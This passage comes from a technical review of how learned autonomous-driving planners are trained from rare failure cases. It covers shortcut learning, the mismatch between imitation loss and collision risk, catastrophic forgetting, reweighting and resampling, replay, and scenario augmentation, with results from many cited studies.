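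These problems persist. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists three shortcuts in learned planners: copying the expert's previous action, relying on the car's own speed and motion, and depending on the target point, a position on the route ahead that marks where to go. KE:SAI organised its whole training procedure around the last two. It reports that planners steer towards target points even when these lie off the road, and that those relying on the car's own speed brake too late when the vehicle ahead slows down. Training first without target points and adding them later worked better than providing them from the start.

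Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, measured how much planners depend on speed by giving them false speed readings. Setting the speed input to zero in VAD, a widely used camera-based planner, raised its average open-loop error from 0.61 to 5.54 metres and its collision rate from 0.28% to 2.18%. Its closed-loop driving score fell from 44 to 15. The average error of their own planner, which was designed to rely less on speed, also rose with the false reading, from 0.47 to 4.08 metres.

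These figures overstate the shortcut somewhat. Any planner needs to know how fast the car is going, and one that receives a speed of zero may sensibly plan to pull away. Relying on speed is a shortcut only when something in the scene should have led to a different plan. *Driving on Memory* gives a clearer example. The planner without cameras sometimes stopped at red lights or pedestrian crossings it could not see. In most of these cases, the recorded speed and acceleration showed that the human driver had already started to brake.

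That cue exists only while a human is driving. In a test of only 14 scenes, the planner without cameras scored 87.1 in open loop and 72.3 in closed loop, where its own driving determined its speed. The original planner, which used cameras, scored 86.6 and 88.2. A planner that relies on a shortcut can therefore score well in open loop but poorly in closed loop.

Other recent studies find different kinds of shortcut. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes how a planner that associates straight lanes with vehicles driving straight may discount a car that has begun to cut in. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven recent planners in CARLA on 17 new types of scenario and reported strong shortcut learning. They argue that earlier benchmarks often reused training scenarios, so a good result could reflect memorisation. Planners built on models that can explain their decisions in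 words are no less prone to shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark in which accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with the accuracy of planned trajectories.

The evidence that planners learn shortcuts is therefore strong and comes from many teams, but most of it is from planners trained on large datasets of ordinary driving. Fine-tuning on a few failures should make shortcuts more likely, because the data contains fewer counterexamples, but these studies do not test that.

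### Distance is not danger

Even with a perfect view and plenty of data, the imitation loss measures the wrong thing. At J, a human travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² and stops after ten metres, two metres short of the pedestrian. A planned trajectory that brakes just as hard but half a second later needs fifteen metres to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. On another day, the road is clear and the human crosses at a steady 10 m/s, while the planner proposes 9 m/s.

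Over eight seconds, with two positions per second, the late stop has an average displacement error (ADE) of 4.4 metres and the slow crossing 4.3. If the distances are squared before averaging, the harmless crossing gets the larger penalty, 23.4 against 20.8. A planner can therefore reduce its loss by matching the human's cruising speed more closely, without becoming any less likely to hit someone.

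Published results show the same mismatch between average error and collision rate. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, the planners VAD and SparseDrive both had an average error of 0.61 metres, but collision rates of 0.28% and 0.10%. Two additions to Tang and colleagues' own planner cut its average error from 0.58 to 0.47 metres, but its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.12%. VAD had larger errors on turns than on straight roads (0.91 metres against 0.62), yet collided less often on turns (0.18% against 0.33%). Collision rates this low probably reflect few collisions, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

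Small errors in heading can matter more than small errors in position. Gao and colleagues took turns that three planners normally completed and disturbed the car at the entrance to the junction. Moving it five centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. Rotating it by four degrees towards the planner's weaker side caused failures in 3 of 17 turns for one planner, 5 of 27 for another and 14 of 44 for the third. They also found that following a wrong plan for half a second moves the car by at most ten centimetres but turns it by three to six degrees. Such a small displacement adds little to a loss computed on positions, but the change in heading can be enough to put the car off the road a few seconds later.

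Retraining can lower a planner's ADE while also lowering its closed-loop score. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated PlanTF, the imitation-trained planner of Cheng and colleagues, with new driving data. The final planner had a lower ADE than the original in 6 of 12 runs, but a lower closed-loop score in all 12. The closed-loop test had only 56 scenarios, and some of the individual differences are within its margin of error. Still, a developer who released updates because they lowered ADE would have approved six planners that appeared to drive worse.

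### Forgetting ordinary driving

The last rule in the table, braking at every junction, does harm beyond K. A planner uses the same weights at J as when following a car or changing lanes. Fine-tuning on the ten stops adjusts those weights to reduce the error at J, but the loss doesn't measure how the adjustments affect driving elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting.

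Li and colleagues give the most detailed measurements for planners. They divided nuPlan data into seven groups by scenario label and fine-tuned two planners on one group after another. With all weights free to change, PlanTF's closed-loop score fell from 0.53 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Diffusion Planner's fell from 0.82 to 0.54. PlanTF had passed 32 of the 56 test scenarios before fine-tuning. Afterwards it failed 19 of those and passed only 4 that it had failed before.

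Changing fewer weights did not reliably help. When Li and colleagues froze Diffusion Planner and trained only small added layers, amounting to 0.6% of its parameters, its score dropped further, to 0.32. Most of that drop came from training on one group, labelled "stationary", which raised the average open-loop error on the other six by 8.2 metres. This happened wherever the group came in the sequence, although training on the next group largely reversed it. Li and colleagues caution that their training procedure may have contributed, because they left out a weight-averaging step that the planner's released version uses.

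When trained on all the groups together instead, Diffusion Planner with the added layers scored 0.82 and PlanTF scored 0.48, so much of the drop in score came from learning the groups separately. But PlanTF's decline doesn't quite fit the usual pattern of forgetting, in which a model learns something and later loses it. Averaged over its 12 runs, PlanTF's closed-loop score on each group was already 0.13 below the starting planner's just after training on that group, and it hardly changed afterward. In the main run, a large part of this drop came from the first update, which used a type of data the planner had already seen in its original training.

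Improvements and regressions can also cancel out in an average. In the main run, a typical update to PlanTF changed the pass-or-fail result of 26–29% of scenarios outside the group the planner had just trained on, while the overall pass rate moved by no more than six percentage points. Some of this is noise, since two runs with different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Still, a fleet operator would want to know which junctions had got worse, even if others had improved.

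It is hard to say what these results imply for fine-tuning on failures. Each group held more than 11,000 samples, mostly of ordinary driving, and in five groups fewer than 5% of the samples matched the label. A set of a few hundred failures is much narrower, which should make forgetting worse, but it also needs fewer training steps, which should reduce forgetting. When Li and colleagues cut every group to 10,000 samples and shortened the training accordingly, training on the "stationary" group did about half as much damage.

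Results from other kinds of planner are mixed. *MindDrive* (2025) trains a planner by trial and error in simulation. Its driving score fell from 78.0 to 73.7 when training continued beyond two rounds, which the paper attributes to forgetting. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, report that fine-tuning general vision-language models for driving erodes the broad knowledge that made them attractive. By contrast, one of Gao and colleagues' fine-tuned planners lost only 0.35 points on NAVSIM. Many teams take precautions anyway. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) mixes takeover records with the original training data, and Yang and colleagues penalise the new planner for departing too far from the old one.

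### Two meanings of overfitting

Papers on this subject use "overfitting" for different problems. It can mean that a planner fits common driving too closely and so fails when something rare happens. Tang and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense when they describe overfitting to the statistics of a benchmark in which about three quarters of the driving is straight ahead. It can also mean that a planner fits a handful of failures too closely, as Yang and colleagues use it when they warn about sparse takeover data. *MindDrive* uses it for fitting recent experience at the expense of older skills.

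The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can aggravate the other. Giving the ten stops more weight in training counters dilution, since errors on them then add more to the loss, but it also makes the planner more likely to learn "brake at J". The two problems also need different tests. Poor results on rare events of every kind would suggest that the planner fits common driving too closely. If it fits the training failures too closely, it would do better on those than on new failures, particularly ones at other sites.

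Few studies of takeover data report that second comparison. Studies that retrained a planner directly on its failures have found average gains. In the bus study, for example, the overall score rose from 44.56 to 51.53. Yang and colleagues tested on more than 2,500 past takeovers but give no separate score for the 756 cases used in training, so their results cannot show whether the planner overfitted. All the test scenarios came from takeovers, so the results also don't show how retraining affected ordinary driving.

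A planner can overfit even when its average performance improves, because it may get better at the sites it trained on and worse at others. When a more elaborate method beats plain retraining, the plain version may have overfitted, but it may instead have had bad labels or too few examples of what not to do. Gao and colleagues' experiment with simulated pushes comes closer to measuring overfitting directly, because the extra data helped with the deviations used in training but not with the planner's own driving. But the pushes were artificial, and learning to recover from them doesn't necessarily mean that a planner has memorised a particular junction.

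## Reweighting and resampling rare cases

The most direct answer to dilution is to make rare cases count for more in training. Give each case $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the imitation loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 junction crossings, a planner that cannot see the pedestrian must choose one speed for all of them. With equal weights, the loss is the ordinary one, and the speed that minimizes it is 9.9 m/s. Giving each of the ten stops a weight of $w$ lowers that speed to $9900/(990+10w)$. At $w = 99$ it is 5 m/s, which is needlessly slow on a clear road and still too fast for the pedestrian. A planner that can see the pedestrian doesn't have to compromise, and the weight makes it learn the stops earlier in training.

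### Weighting a case or drawing it more often

Training works through the data in small random batches, so there are two ways to apply a weight. One is to draw all $N$ cases equally often and multiply each one's gradient $g_i$ (the change to the network that it calls for) by $w_i/\bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. The other is to draw case $i$ with probability $w_i/\sum_j w_j$ and leave its gradient alone. The average result is the same:

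$$\sum_i \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}\,g_i \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,g_i$$

This is a case of importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another.

The gradient noise differs, though. Suppose the data holds 10,000 ordinary frames with weight 1 and ten rare frames with weight 1,000, so that each group has half the total weight. If every frame is equally likely to be drawn and the weights are applied to the loss, about nine in ten batches of 100 contain no rare frame. When a batch does contain one, that frame has about ten times the weight of the other 99 combined. If frames are instead drawn in proportion to their weights, every batch contains about fifty rare frames, and the steps are much steadier. If all the gradients were the same size, the mean square of a single draw's contribution would be 250 times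 larger with loss weighting than with weighted draws. Many teams also clip gradients, which caps the size of each step. The cap mostly affects batches with a heavily weighted frame, so loss weighting then gives rare cases less emphasis than their weights suggest.

The drawback of weighted drawing is repetition. In 10,010 draws, equivalent to one pass through this dataset, each rare frame comes up about 500 times, and about 60% of the ordinary frames never come up.

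### What heavy weights cost

The effective sample size, which measures how much information clustered records carry, has a version for weighted cases. If the cases are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

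For the 10,010 frames above, that is $20{,}000^2 / (10{,}000 + 10 \times 1{,}000^2)$, or about 40. Smaller weights cost much less:

| Weight on each of the ten rare frames | Rare frames' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10,010 |
| 15 | 1.5% | 8,410 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 40 |

The effective sample size of 40 applies to an average over both groups. A planner that can distinguish the groups still has 10,000 examples of ordinary driving to learn from, but only ten of the rare kind, whatever their weight. Upweighting those ten gives any oddity in them a large influence on the planner.

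### Weights based on how the human drove

Many schemes derive the weights from rarity. For the planner FlowDrive, Wang and colleagues tried two versions, both with weighted draws. If a fraction $f_c$ of the training samples belongs to category $c$, each of them gets the weight

$$w_c = \frac{1}{f_c + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops the weight of a tiny category from exploding. Without it, every category would supply the same share of the draws. In the first version the categories were nuPlan's scenario labels. In the second they were twenty groups of similar trajectories, found with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

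On 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic, FlowDrive scored 81.91 without weighting, 80.08 with weighting by label and 85.37 with weighting by trajectory. Weighting by label did little to reduce the large share of stationary samples and gave more weight to some trajectories that were already common. With weighting by trajectory, the score rose from 83.45 with five clusters to 85.08 with ten, but thirty clusters were no better than twenty.

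The average score rose, and scenarios that begin with a left turn improved from 67.78 to 76.29, but four of the fourteen scenario types got worse. The largest drop, from 86.32 to 81.24, was in following a vehicle in the same lane, though only fifteen scenarios tested that. Wang and colleagues also retrained another planner, Diffusion Planner, with the trajectory weights and report an average gain of 4.49% over seven tests. More than half of that average comes from interPlan, a test that adds hazards such as pedestrians who suddenly cross. The score there rose from 24.71 to 29.26.

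The weights can also follow the density of the human's actions, with no categories at all. Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, estimate that density by placing a small bell curve $K$ of width $h$ on each recorded action and adding them up:

$$\hat{g}(a) = \frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{j=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{a - a_j}{h}\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\hat{g}(a_i)}$$

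Steady driving straight ahead gets the smallest weight. The rarest action in the data was the short, strong acceleration after a traffic light turns green.

The training data came from eight routes in one simulated town, taken from a set of ten that lasted about 36 minutes in total. In a second, unseen town, the planner trained by ordinary cloning had a driving score of 34 out of 100 and ran 3.08 red lights per kilometre. With the weights, the planner scored 98 and ran no red lights. This is by far the largest gain in any of these studies, but the task was narrow. The planner only had to follow the route and obey the lights, with no pedestrians or other vehicles. The formula also gives the most weight to the most unusual action, even if that action was a driver's needless swerve.

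Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, use fixed rules for braking and pulling away. A training sample gets extra weight if the human's next five seconds include any of the following:

- braking harder than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second, or harder than 3 m/s² at any moment
- a fall in speed of more than 30%
- sustained acceleration from a standstill
- acceleration above 2.5 m/s², or a gain in speed of more than 2 m/s

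If several braking rules apply, only the largest weight counts, and the same goes for acceleration rules. The two resulting weights are multiplied, and the product is capped at 15. The weights in each batch are then scaled to average 1, because larger weights would otherwise increase the whole loss, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

Hard braking occurred in about 1.5% of Sudhakar and colleagues' frames and pulling away from rest in about 2.8%. The weights alone reduced the average displacement error over three seconds from 0.274 to 0.264 metres at traffic lights and from 0.268 to 0.259 elsewhere. The study's larger gains, including a fall in red-light overshoots from 7.3% to 6.8%, came from a model that also learned to output the state of the light and the position of the stop line. They did not measure how well the model with weights alone obeyed the lights. All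 their tests were open-loop, so it is unknown whether the one-centimetre improvement made the car drive better.

In takeover records, drivers who react late have to brake hard, so weighting hard braking would put the most emphasis on some of the worst examples of how to handle the hazard.

### Weights based on the scene or on disagreement

Braking for a red light and braking for a crash ahead can produce the same trajectory. Any scheme that looks only at the trajectory puts the ten stops at junction J in the same group as thousands of routine ones. Mirkhani, Khamidehi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPS*, therefore group cases by scene and trajectory together, using a network known as a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder). It works as follows:

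1. An encoder turns the road, the surrounding vehicles and the car's past and future motion into a list of numbers, $z$.
2. The network replaces $z$ with the nearest of 64 learned vectors, the codebook $e_1,\dots,e_{64}$. The number of the chosen vector, $k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert$, becomes the case's cluster.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct the case from that vector alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Cases therefore share a cluster when one vector describes them all reasonably well.
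4. A planner then trains on weighted draws, with each case's weight based on the inverse frequency of its cluster.

One of the resulting clusters consisted mostly of parked cars pulling out in front of the vehicle. Mirkhani and colleagues trained on about 563,000 samples from the CARLA simulator and tested in closed loop on the Bench2Drive benchmark's 220 short scenarios. Each planner ran once with perfect information about the scene and once with cameras.

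| Sampling | Driving score, perfect information | Driving score, cameras | Scenarios passed, cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 62.26 | 59.49 | 48.16% |
| Clusters by start and end point | 59.63 | 57.06 | 46.16% |
| Clusters by three-second trajectory | 62.60 | 60.64 | 48.69% |
| More draws for cases with a high loss | 61.18 | 60.42 | 47.98% |
| VQ-VAE clusters | 68.91 | 66.76 | 52.87% |

Clustering by trajectory helped much less here than in FlowDrive. The planner and simulator were different, and the training data already came from short scenarios chosen for variety, so it had less imbalance to correct.

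Scene information explains only part of the VQ-VAE's advantage. When Mirkhani and colleagues hid the other vehicles from the clustering network, the camera planner's driving score barely changed, at 66.6. When they also hid the map, the score fell to 63.8, still 4.3 points above uniform sampling. Including the other vehicles did make the planner faster, cutting the average time to finish a scenario from 69 seconds to 50. The study does not report variation across repeated training runs, and cloned planners can vary noticeably between random seeds, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

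Another option is to find the cases that confuse a model. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, trained five small cloned planners, each on a different 80% of the data, and measured how much their outputs disagreed. For a situation $s$, the score is the variance of the five outputs, summed over the two parts of the action, acceleration and turning:

$$u(s) = \operatorname{Var}_k\!\left[a^{(k)}_{\text{accel}}(s)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_k\!\left[a^{(k)}_{\text{turn}}(s)\right]$$

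Situations with a high score came up more often in training. Guillen-Perez compared this score with two other signals, the rarity of the human's action and a hand-written danger score based on factors such as jerk and distance from the lane centre, and applied each signal either to single moments or to whole scenarios.

The final planners learned by offline reinforcement learning, which also uses recorded driving but trains the planner to earn a high reward. The reward here included penalties for getting too close to other road users. On 1,000 held-out scenarios from Waymo's data, the planner trained with uniform sampling collided in 16.0%. Weighting single moments reduced that to 8.0% with the danger score, 6.5% with action rarity and 5.5% with disagreement. Weighting whole scenarios reduced it to 11.5%, 9.0% and 8.5%, respectively.

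The true effect of weighting may be somewhat smaller, because the paper's description of training suggests that the weighted planners also had an imitation term in their loss. A second baseline with that term added collided in 14.0% of scenarios. The main text and the appendix also give different learning rates and numbers of training steps.

These results do not transfer directly to cloning. A planner can learn why an emphasised moment matters from a reward that penalises near misses, but not from the imitation loss. Disagreement can also be high in safe situations, such as when some drivers would go and others would wait.

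### Why weights can stop mattering

Weighting affects which cases a network fits best when it cannot fit them all, so it has less effect once the network is large enough to fit every case. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, about the same as the 78% agreement between runs that differed only in their random seed.

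Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a similar result for the squared error, the loss in the behaviour cloning formula. ("ERM", empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than training cases:

1. Each training step changes the parameters by a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The weights alter the multiples, but the inputs stay the same.
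2. From a given starting point, training can therefore only reach parameter settings that differ from the start by such a sum.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of those settings fits every case perfectly.
4. Any training that brings the error to zero must end there, whatever the weights.

The result extends to very wide neural networks trained in small steps, where the difference between weighted and unweighted training shrinks towards zero as the width grows. This holds even when the example weights change during training, as long as each settles at a value above zero.

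The mathematics differs slightly for classifiers because their loss approaches zero without reaching it. In the linear case, the boundary between two classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so the number of examples and their weights don't affect its final position. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the theory for deep networks. Planners that score candidate trajectories usually learn the scores with a classification loss, so the theory for classifiers is relevant to them.

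When ordinary cases are removed rather than given a small weight, the network no longer has to fit them, and Byrd and Lipton found that removal did change the final predictions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the same contrast in data with a misleading cue. Giving more weight to the minority that contradicted the cue failed in large networks, but discarding part of the majority worked. They argue that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A network can use the cue for the majority and memorise the exceptions, and reweighting does not make that any harder. A planner could likewise keep the rule "drive through junctions" and memorise the ten stops at J. However, matching the ten stops one for one would mean discarding 980 of the 990 clear crossings.

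Two common precautions, early stopping and L2 regularisation, can preserve some of the effect of reweighting. Early stopping ends training while the case weights still matter. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, compared with the typical three or four passes for fine-tuning that model. L2 regularisation penalises large network weights, which can stop the network from fitting every case exactly. The amount of emphasis then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the case weights, so it is hard to set deliberately. Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

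### Whether this happens in planners

The planner studies show that weights can help, at least at the point where each team stopped training, but they provide much less evidence about whether the benefit would last. Antonelo and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they evaluated their weighted and unweighted planners every eight passes. The weighted planner learned to complete all ten routes in the training town and could still do so at the end, while the unweighted one never did. The benefit did not fade in that experiment, although the dataset was small enough for a network to memorise.

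Wang and colleagues trained FlowDrive for 400 passes but used the version from pass 110. Its score with reactive traffic peaked between passes 60 and 80 and then fell. They think the planner had begun to memorise how the recorded vehicles around it behaved. Their curves cover only the weighted planner, so they don't show whether its advantage over the unweighted one also shrank.

The effect of weights is likely to last longer in large-scale training. Human drivers do different things in nearly identical situations, and a modest network trained on a million samples probably can't reproduce them all. It must then trade errors on some cases against errors on others, and the weights continue to influence that tradeoff. Fine-tuning on a few hundred failures is closer to what the theory assumes, since a network can fit so few cases exactly. Weights may therefore be least reliable for fine-tuning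 on rare failures, where engineers most want to use them. Checking this would require training the same planner with and without weights for much longer than usual, then comparing the two on rare cases from new places.

### Protecting what the planner already knows

Drawing rare cases more often leaves fewer draws for ordinary driving, and fine-tuning on failures alone leaves none. The usual guard against forgetting is replay, which mixes old training data into every batch. If a share $\lambda$ of each batch comes from the failures, the expected loss is

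$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}}$$

This is also reweighting, and the weights can be extreme. The bus planner of Yang and colleagues had about a million original samples and 756 failures. In an even mix, each failure would come up about 1,300 times for every pass through the old data, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ about 150 times. A small $\lambda$ protects ordinary driving and slows memorisation, but the planner also takes longer to correct its failures. Mixing does not always prevent a decline either. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on all the groups of scenarios together kept Diffusion Planner's score from falling, but PlanTF's still fell.

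The other guard is a stability penalty, which keeps the new planner's output close to that of the old planner, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}}\left[\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(s) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of situations where it applies. The penalty needs no human trajectories, because an engineer can compute the old planner's outputs for any situation. Some versions instead penalise changes to the network's weights, which needs no reference situations but controls the driving less directly.

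The penalty's effect depends heavily on the choice of reference situations. Suppose the old planner drove through at 10 m/s when the pedestrian stepped out at J, and the human stopped. If the penalty applies to that same moment with $\beta = 1$, the loss is $v^2 + (v-10)^2$, which is lowest at 5 m/s, so the new planner still drives through at half the old speed. Applying the penalty only where the old planner drove well avoids this conflict.

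Neither guard rules out "brake at J" unless the old data or the reference situations include uneventful passes through J. A fleet can save these passes along with its takeovers with almost no extra effort.

### What weights cannot add

A weight of 1,000 on the ten stops at J has the same effect on the loss as storing each record 1,000 times. The pedestrian still steps out only at J, and nothing in the data shows the planner what to do when one steps out at K. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained with their method cannot produce behaviour that is missing from the logs. FlowDrive's rare trajectories were a more promising target for reweighting or resampling because they came from several cities and many roads.

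Heavy weights also reduce the effective sample size more when the rare frames are clustered. The earlier figure of 40 applies only if the ten rare frames are independent. If they all come from one junction, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the effective sample size drops to about 7.

Weights can at least correct for an uneven spread of failures. In the earlier invented dataset, one of 20 junctions supplied half of the 756 cases, which reduced the effective sample size to about 8. Dividing each record's weight by the number of records from its junction gives all 20 junctions equal influence and raises the effective sample size to about 38. At the correlation assumed in that dataset, 20 junctions can give an effective sample size of at most 40. Only cases from elsewhere, or cases altered enough to stand in for them, can raise that limit.

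## Making more failure cases by augmentation

Augmentation makes a new training case by altering a recorded situation $s$ into $s'$ and pairing $s'$ with an action $a'$ for the planner to copy. Producing $s'$ mostly takes geometry and graphics. Finding the right $a'$ is harder, because no human drove in $s'$.

At junction J, the human driver was travelling at 10 m/s, braked at 5 m/s² and stopped after 10 metres, two metres short of the pedestrian. If an engineer raises the starting speed to 12 m/s but keeps the human's braking as the action to copy, the car needs 14.4 metres to stop and has only 12. A planner trained on this new case learns to brake too weakly to avoid the pedestrian. Any augmentation method therefore needs a reliable source for the new action, such as the human's original path, a path-finding algorithm, a rule-based driver or a reward.

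### Moving the vehicle itself

The simplest augmentation changes the car's own starting state. *ChauffeurNet*, by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), introduced synthetic perturbed trajectories to counter covariate shift, and Cheng and colleagues say the practice has been common since. The recordings contain no car that has drifted half a metre off course, so the engineer moves the car there and trains the planner to return. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require the planner to drive or the expert to do any more work.

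Cheng and colleagues tested which parts of the procedure matter:

1. Add random noise to the car's current state and smooth its past path to match.
2. Re-centre all coordinates on the car's new position.
3. Compute a smooth path from there back to the human's line with an optimiser, and use it as the training target instead of the human's own path.

The table gives closed-loop scores with non-reactive traffic for two versions of the planner. One received only the car's position and heading. The other also received speed, acceleration and steering, which were hidden at random during training.

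| Steps applied | Position and heading only | All inputs, some hidden at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.86 | 77.28 |
| 1 | 74.28 | 77.70 |
| 1 and 2 | 85.99 | 86.48 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 81.35 | 82.95 |

Most of the gain came from re-centring (step 2). When the planner drives, its input coordinates are always centred on the car. Without re-centring, a perturbed car sits half a metre from the origin, which never happens in use. Re-centring keeps the car at the origin and shifts the lanes and the human's path instead, as they would after a real drift.

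The human's path was a better target than the computed one, even though it begins with a small sideways jump. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the computed paths don't resemble human driving, and that the car's controller can smooth out the jump.

Perturbation did not help a version of the planner that also received the car's past motion, which scored 65.84 without augmentation and 65.14 with all three steps. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this version extrapolates from that motion, the inertia shortcut described earlier. Randomly hiding inputs addresses that problem more directly, and the human's action remains correct because the scene has not changed.

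Moving the car does little to help with rare failures. Shifting it slightly in the ten stops at J could produce thousands of cases, but the pedestrian would step out at J in all of them, so the rule "brake at J" would still fit every case. Training with Gao and colleagues' simulated pushes had a similar limit, because it taught recovery from the pushes and little else.

### Putting a hazard into an ordinary scene

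Changing what other road users do can break the link between the hazard and the place. In the junction example, two edits would be enough:

| | Pedestrian steps out | Road clear |
|---|---|---|
| Junction J | Recorded: stop | Edited, pedestrian removed: drive through |
| Junction K | Edited, pedestrian added: stop | Recorded: drive through |

Only one of the three rules that fitted the original ten stops, braking for a pedestrian, fits all four cases. A fleet that saves its uneventful passes through J already has the top right case. For the bottom left case, the hazard at a new site, the fleet has to edit existing data or wait for the case to happen.

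Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, automate this kind of edit for vehicles. They start from ordinary recordings in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and proceed as follows:

1. Reconstruct the scene with Gaussian splatting, which represents it as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can render from new viewpoints. Each vehicle is a separate, movable object.
2. Choose a point on the car's recorded path 5 to 15 seconds ahead, and another vehicle that could reach it from the side or from the front.
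3. Plan that vehicle's route with Hybrid A*, a path-finding algorithm for car-like vehicles, and time it to arrive together with the car. The human's recorded path now leads to a collision.
4. Compute an evasive path as the new training target, either a swerve planned with Hybrid A* or a stop along the recorded route.
5. Render the camera images, repair visual defects with an image model, and reject scenes that fail geometric or visual checks.

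In 53 scenes, 979 of 1,060 attempts produced a feasible threat, and 188 finished scenarios passed selection and checking. Theocharous and colleagues fine-tuned two camera-based planners on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. They then tested both on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that puts the planner on a collision course. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 runs that ended in a collision, overall and by type of threat.

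| Planner | All runs | Frontal | Stationary | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, original | 52.7 | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 |
| SparseDrive, nine extra candidates, no fine-tuning | 57.0 | 74.0 | 61.0 | 36.0 |
| SparseDrive, nine extra candidates, fine-tuned | 28.2 | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 |
| UniAD, original | 66.7 | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 |
| UniAD, fine-tuned | 65.2 | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 |

Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive trajectories to the fixed set of 18 from which SparseDrive chooses. The additions alone made it collide more often, so the improvement came from fine-tuning. UniAD barely improved in closed loop, although its open-loop error on 20 held-out generated scenarios fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres at three seconds. The researchers suggest that SparseDrive benefited from having evasive manoeuvres among its candidates, but did not test this.

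The large gain reported for SparseDrive probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five training passes and then declined, and the reported figures come from the second pass. Choosing a version by its closed-loop performance can inflate the result. Overfitting to 100 scenarios would explain the later decline, though other causes are possible. The study also has no control fine-tuned only on the ordinary scenes, so it can't separate the effect of the new cases from that of extra training.

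The edited images may also create a new shortcut. Every rendered frame in the training mix came from a scenario with a threat and every real frame came from ordinary driving, so a planner could learn to take evasive action whenever an image looks rendered. NeuroNCAP uses different rendering software, which makes this less likely, but its images are still rendered and its runs also contain threats. Adding rendered scenes of ordinary driving to the training data would remove the cue.

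A computed target can be safe without being good driving. Theocharous and colleagues note that their paths do not account for full vehicle dynamics, comfort or human driving style. Swerves begin about 25 metres before the conflict point, or 2.5 seconds at 10 m/s, even if the threat was visible earlier. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, the fine-tuned SparseDrive's error at three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. An increase that large suggests that fine-tuning also changed the planner's ordinary driving, though not necessarily its safety.

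### Keeping the hazard plausible

A generated vehicle may behave in ways that no real driver would. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier generators select for near-collisions or harsh avoidance manoeuvres, which makes the other vehicles too aggressive. Their alternative generates 32 possible paths for the other vehicle, keeps the six that come closest to the planner's car, and picks the one most similar to known unsafe driving. They refined the similarity measure on 144 crash scenarios extracted from surveillance video.

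The generated threats were used to train driving agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in simulation and training favours those that earn a high reward. Averaged over seven test settings, agents trained without generated threats completed 36.1% of scenarios, while those trained with threats from GOOSE, an earlier generator, completed 31.2%. Two other generators, CAT and SEAL, gave 36.8% and 39.8%, and the more realistic selection raised these to 40.4% and 42.8%.

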